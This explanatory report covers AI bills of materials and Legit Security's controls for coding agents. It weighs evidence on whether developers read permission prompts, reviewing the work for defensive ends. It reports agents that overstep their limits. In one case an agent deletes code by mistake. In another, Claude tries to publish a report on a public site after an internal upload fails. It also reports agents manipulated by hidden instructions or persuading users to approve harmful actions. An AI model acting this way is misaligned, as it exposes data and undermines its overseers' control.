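The G7 document is the main official guidance, and it is voluntary. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following it could help companies meet some duties under the European Union's AI Act. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that it expects the guidance to change as AI develops. CISA's general guidance of July 2026 also applies to AI software, but adds no AI fields and refers readers to the G7 document. The European Union's Cyber Resilience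 Act does require manufacturers to provide an ordinary SBOM for products with digital elements.

Agents are the largest gap. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered a separate element for how much an AI system may decide on its own, but left it out partly because countries may handle this differently. Researchers have proposed lists that would cover agents, such as the "Agent Bill of Materials" in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). It would include MCP servers and the standing instructions given to a model, but it is still a concept without a working tool. Legit was therefore listing MCP servers before there was an agreed way to describe them, and customers have no common standard for judging its list.

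### How far a list can be trusted

Much of the information an AI-BOM calls for may not be publicly available. Erfan and colleagues used a free tool from OWASP, a software security organization, to generate AI-BOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The AI-BOMs scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness. All of them had the basic required fields, but on average they filled only about 20 percent of the documentation fields, such as limitations and ethical considerations. About 39 percent named a dataset, and 73 percent included a license.

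The tool may have missed some information that publishers did provide. Nearly every model got exactly 40 percent for one group of fields, which suggests that the tool seldom looks for the other fields in that group. The score also measures only whether a field has an entry, not whether the entry is true. Even so, a company that buys a product to compile its AI-BOM should expect many blanks, because software can't recover facts that a publisher never disclosed.

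A correct list can also go out of date without anyone changing the code. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) describes how an agent gains power when someone connects a new tool, widens a password's access or removes a required approval. The model and the software inventory may look the same. If someone raised the refund limit for the shop's AI assistant from $50 to $5,000, every entry in the table would still be accurate. CISA recommends a new SBOM for each release, but that would miss changes made between releases. Continuous scanning of the kind Legit sells is better, provided it checks permissions as well as names.

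Reputation is the weakest of the signals in Legit's products. In May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI model that installed password-stealing software became the top trending item on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) concluded that these numbers were almost certainly inflated, since all but ten of the accounts that liked it had names that looked automatically generated. Legit hasn't explained in its announcements how it calculates reputation, and a careful method might discount such numbers. A low rating may justify a closer look at a model, but the other checks are still needed when the rating is high.

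Even a complete and current list doesn't show that its components are safe. The G7 group states that an AI-BOM "by itself is not sufficient" and that companies need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. The list is most useful once someone else has found a problem. After HiddenLayer's warning, a company with good records could have quickly identified and wiped the computers of developers who had downloaded the fake model. By then the malware might already have taken their passwords, so the company would have needed to stop the files from running to prevent the theft.

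## Enforcing rules, from release checks to the developer's machine

An organization that has listed its AI tools and models still needs policies that software can apply automatically to prevent misuse. Each policy pairs a condition with a consequence. At the online shop, for example, if a change contains a password, nobody can add the change to the main copy of the code. The automatic check that applies a policy is called a guardrail. It can issue a warning, pause the change while someone decides, or block it.

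A company can place guardrails at several points in the pipeline. When a developer opens a pull request, asking colleagues to accept a change, the repository can block the change until a scanner has run and someone has approved it. The build server can stop if it has downloaded a library with a known serious flaw. Before release, the last automated step can block the package's upload to the cloud. Developers can respond more easily to a check at the pull request because they still remember the change. A release check covers more because it can examine the finished package with all its libraries.

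### The rules of February 2024

When Legit Security launched AI discovery in February 2024, it said customers could use its product to make sure a human reviews all AI-generated code. It also promised guardrails to keep vulnerable code, including code from AI tools, out of production.

The human-review rule depends on detecting AI authorship, and that detection is unreliable. The release rule applies to all code, so it doesn't need that detection, but it does depend on the scanner, and a false alarm can hold up a harmless release. In Legit Security's April 2025 post *Announcing New Legit ASPM AI Capabilities*, Caspi wrote that AI had cut false alarms in the company's secrets scanner by "up to 92%", a best-case figure that covers only secrets.

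A company could avoid the authorship problem by requiring human review of every change, but the reading adds up. Caspi writes that Legit now handles hundreds of code changes a day. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company makes 300 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review:

300 changes × 10 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours of reading a day

That is an hour each for 50 developers, which is a burden but possible. Ten developers would need five hours each. At two minutes per change, the total would fall to ten hours, but few people can properly review a change to a payment system that quickly.

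Some evidence suggests that reviewers already spend less effort on AI-assisted code. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, cite research that found developers merged pull requests co-authored by AI faster than human-only ones, with fewer recorded comments and reviews, though those changes may also have been simpler. Legit Security itself seems to have lost confidence in the rule. In *Enterprise POV*, an unsigned post from January 2026, the company writes that manual review "cannot keep up". A more workable version would require human review for changes that touch payments, logins or customer data, and enforcing it would not require detecting AI use.

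### From the pull request to the code editor

Over the next two years, Legit moved its checks closer to the moment when a person or an AI tool writes the code. On April 29, Legit Security (2025) added AI-generated repair suggestions to pull-request checks, so that developers could see a possible fix along with the problem. Caspi said in the announcement that organizations' understanding of how they govern their code had "dropped dramatically", though he gave no measurements. At the RSA Conference, a large security trade event that week, he said the goal was to reduce the manual work of finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In his signed post, he stressed that customers could decide whether and where to use the AI features.

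On June 30, Legit Security (2025) released an MCP server that connects coding assistants to its security findings. According to the company's *Meet Legit MCP*, a developer can ask the assistant which flaws in a project an attacker could exploit, or tell it to fix the serious ones in a file. Caspi's claim that this made secure coding "100 times easier" is a slogan rather than a measured result. In CIO Influence's *Interview with Liav Caspi, Co-Founder & CTO at Legit Security*, he said more specifically that developers could generate a fix within minutes instead of waiting for tickets and planning meetings. That benefit is plausible, but a tool that works on request can't enforce rules on developers who don't use it.

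A month later Legit Security offered automated repair at three levels, which it called basic, semi-automated and fully automated. The company didn't explain in its announcement what a person still has to approve at each level. This matters because an automated repair is itself AI-generated code, which a human should review under the rule from February 2024. Caspi expected security and compliance to "take a backseat" as teams built faster, and presented automated repair as the answer.

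Legit Security launched VibeGuard on November 12, 2025, putting the rules into the code editor. *Introducing VibeGuard* (Legit Security, 2025) describes how security staff could give agents a file of instructions on writing secure code, and could approve, block or flag the models and MCP servers that developers used. They could also block agents from files that often contain passwords. VibeGuard raised an alert if a developer switched an agent into "YOLO mode", in which the agent acts without asking permission. The instruction file is the weakest of these controls because an agent may fail to follow it, whereas blocking access to a password file doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

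The launch announcement quoted Fuchs, the chief executive. Caspi commented in April 2026, when Legit Security (2026) announced that the research firm Gartner had listed VibeGuard as an example product. He said "the old world of application security" couldn't keep pace with the amount of code AI was generating.

VibeGuard 2.0, a desktop application that finds the coding agents on a developer's computer and monitors the commands they run, followed on August 3, 2026. Many agents now work from the command line, outside the editor, and Legit Security (2026) pointed out that users can easily remove editor extensions. The announced features include blocking dangerous operations and preventing users from bypassing "essential protections", although Caspi said in the same announcement that the goal was "enhancing agents rather than blocking".

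### What happened when Legit blocked its own engineers

Caspi explained his thinking two days later, on August 5, in the Legit Security post *Secure Fast, Not Slow*. He writes that the company at first saw only two options. It could approve every operation and send each new MCP server through the security or IT department, or it could let developers work at full speed and accept that something would eventually go wrong. There had already been near misses, including an agent that deleted code by mistake. Legit instead built its own controls, which became VibeGuard, and tried them on its own engineers.

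One control stopped engineers from sharing passwords and tokens with AI tools. Caspi's reason is sound, since a secret pasted into an AI session can end up in history files on the laptop and in the agent's memory, where an unchecked plugin may find it. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, reports a related problem in public code. It found that 3.2 percent of commits (saved code changes) made with Claude Code leaked secrets, compared with 1.5 percent of all public commits. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool, because developers decide what to publish.

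But agents sometimes needed a token, for instance to query a test database, and the control offered no safe way to provide one. Some engineers deleted the control and some complained. Others put their keys in places "far less safe than where they started" to get the agent working again, and Caspi considers this group the most dangerous. He doesn't say how many engineers were in each group.

He concludes from this that "if you don't provide a golden path, AI will find a dangerous one." The term "golden path" was already common among engineers who build internal development tools. Datadog, a monitoring company, uses it to mean a development workflow that an organization supports. Legit Security had also published a similar idea in March 2026, writing that the most successful teams "made security easy enough that people want to use it". Caspi adds that he thinks agents pursue a goal more literally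 than people do, without weighing the consequences of how they reach it.

In an incident at Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the agent looked for a dangerous path, as Caspi would predict. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt, which prevented the leak, and asked the user what to do next. The block probably worked because the user could then offer another way.

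Legit's own golden path for secrets works similarly. A developer chooses one credential and gives it to the agent through a dedicated MCP server, for that session only. The method uses the operating system's password store and environment variables, which are settings a program can read while it runs. Caspi writes that the credential never reaches a history file or the agent's long-term memory, and that the method is now company policy. The time limit reduces the chance of a later leak. During the session, however, an agent misled by hidden instructions could still do anything the credential allows, so the credential's permissions should also be narrow.

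For dangerous operations, such as deleting code, changing data or touching a production system, VibeGuard shows the developer a message and lets them decide. Caspi reports that Legit has paused "hundreds of operations" this way and that engineers say almost daily that a message saved them from real damage. This is encouraging, but he gives no exact total or time period. He also gives no error rate, so a reader can't tell how many messages were needless or how often an engineer approved something harmful. Legit did not compare these engineers with a group that worked without the messages. People are likely to mention a message that saved their work and forget the ones they clicked through.

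Caspi also wants agents to check security as they write code. Otherwise, he says, an agent submits code, the pipeline finds a flaw, the agent fixes it and submits it again, and each round takes time and money. He calls the possible saving "measurable" but doesn't give a measurement.

Caspi acknowledges that Legit is still "working toward" identifying code that reaches the pipeline without having passed through its controls. Until it can, security staff may know that VibeGuard is running on a laptop without knowing whether a particular change went through it. This matters because engineers can remove controls, as some did with the earlier one. Release checks are therefore still necessary, because they apply to code from any source.

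### Has Caspi changed his mind about blocking?

In February 2024 Caspi said, "Our aim is to ensure nothing stops developers from delivering". The same announcement promised to stop vulnerable code from reaching production, which would sometimes stop a delivery. He presumably meant that security shouldn't hold up ordinary work. In August 2026 he again writes that the goal is "never to block developers", but he is more careful when he criticizes "hard controls in the middle of their work". A release check comes after that work, and he still lists a strong testing pipeline among the reasons the company used to trust its code.

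So his earlier and later positions are mostly compatible, and the distinction between them makes practical sense. When a release check fails, the developer has already finished the code and has a problem to fix, while a developer blocked in the middle of a task still has a job to finish and can easily use a workaround that is hard to see. The difference is only one of degree, because a developer under pressure can also get a release through by marking a real finding as a false alarm.

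His view of controls on the developer's machine seems to have changed, or at least his company's has. Legit promoted the first VibeGuard largely as a way to restrict and block. By August 2026 Caspi was writing that a block on its own "gets you nowhere". Yet VibeGuard 2.0 still blocks some operations, and its tamper protection restricts engineers who would delete controls. Legit combines blocking with safe routes for legitimate needs and questions to the developer about other actions. That approach is easier to defend than the heading in his post, "Blocking Developers Doesn't Make You Safer", because a company should simply block an agent from reading customers' card numbers if it has no good reason to read them.

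Legit Security describes two of Caspi's webinars without naming a specific control. The company promises governance "without blocking developers" in one on AI-generated code, and *AI-Generated Code and the Next Era of Secure Development* offers best practices for adopting coding agents.

### Whether developers read the messages

Asking the developer works only if the developer considers the question. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also paid for a study that replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers, and 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

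The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Legit's engineers. Anthropic was also promoting an alternative, an automated check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Even so, the result is bad enough that a company shouldn't rely on approval alone.

Caspi could reply that VibeGuard prompts developers only about dangerous operations. If "hundreds" covers a whole engineering team over several months, each engineer sees few messages and is less likely to tire of them. Anthropic's data offers some support for this reply, since users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans contain more to disagree with, though, so attention may not explain the whole difference. A developer who has just clicked through 50 requests from the agent may also treat VibeGuard's message like the others.

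Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than others, possibly because they use agents more. Still, the finding gives little reason to expect warnings about past incidents to solve the problem.

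The wording of a message matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make its effect on files clear. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever is in the script. The reports can't show how often review prevented damage, but they suggest that a message should state the effect, such as "this will delete 4,000 order records". Caspi describes which kinds of operation trigger a message but not what the developer sees.

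Standing rules might reduce the number of questions, but it matters who writes them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of agent actions. They report that rules participants wrote in advance blocked less unauthorized activity than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an AI reviewer. Rules written by a company's security staff might do better, but the study didn't test them.

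OWASP's list of the ten main risks of AI agents (2025) includes cases in which an agent's confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action. Aikido, a security vendor, says the remedies include mandatory confirmation for sensitive actions, clear signs of risk and logs that nobody can alter. Caspi's approach fits the recommendation on confirmation. It would also reduce the danger of persuasion if VibeGuard described the operation instead of repeating the agent's explanation.

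Such a message probably works best as an addition to automatic checks. Even with its automated check switched on, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally. Backups would also help, because they reduce the damage from a mistaken approval. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, respondents called for agents with clear limits, visible actions or reversible effects in more than half of their responses.

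### Who decides, and who watches

Even an attentive developer may be the wrong person to decide. In an unsigned post from August 20, 2026, *Your AI Agent Has New Skills. Can You Trust Them?*, Legit Security says the real test is whether the agent is doing "what the human intended". The developer is usually the best judge of that, but a developer at the online shop might intend to copy real customer records into a test database and have no right to do so. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what its user meant it to do.

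The October 2026 theft from Binance is a harder case because the attackers controlled developers' machines, so a request to confirm that an action was intentional could have gone to them. Caspi's design suits accidents by honest developers better than theft. VibeGuard lets security staff set their own policies and see which commands agents run, which partly answers the objection. For the few actions that could destroy production data or move money, the shop could also require approval from a second person on another computer.

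This oversight requires extensive monitoring. The first VibeGuard recorded which AI tools developers used and continuously monitored their prompts, and version 2.0 lets security staff see agents' commands. Prompts can include half-formed ideas, personal remarks and admissions of confusion that a developer wouldn't put in a pull request. Caspi presents visibility as a basis for trust, and writes that Legit wants to trace code that skipped its controls back to whoever shipped it "and change how they work". He doesn't discuss how long VibeGuard keeps its records, who can read them, or whether managers may use them to judge employees' performance. Developers who object to the monitoring have the same reason to look for workarounds as the engineers whose agents couldn't get a token.
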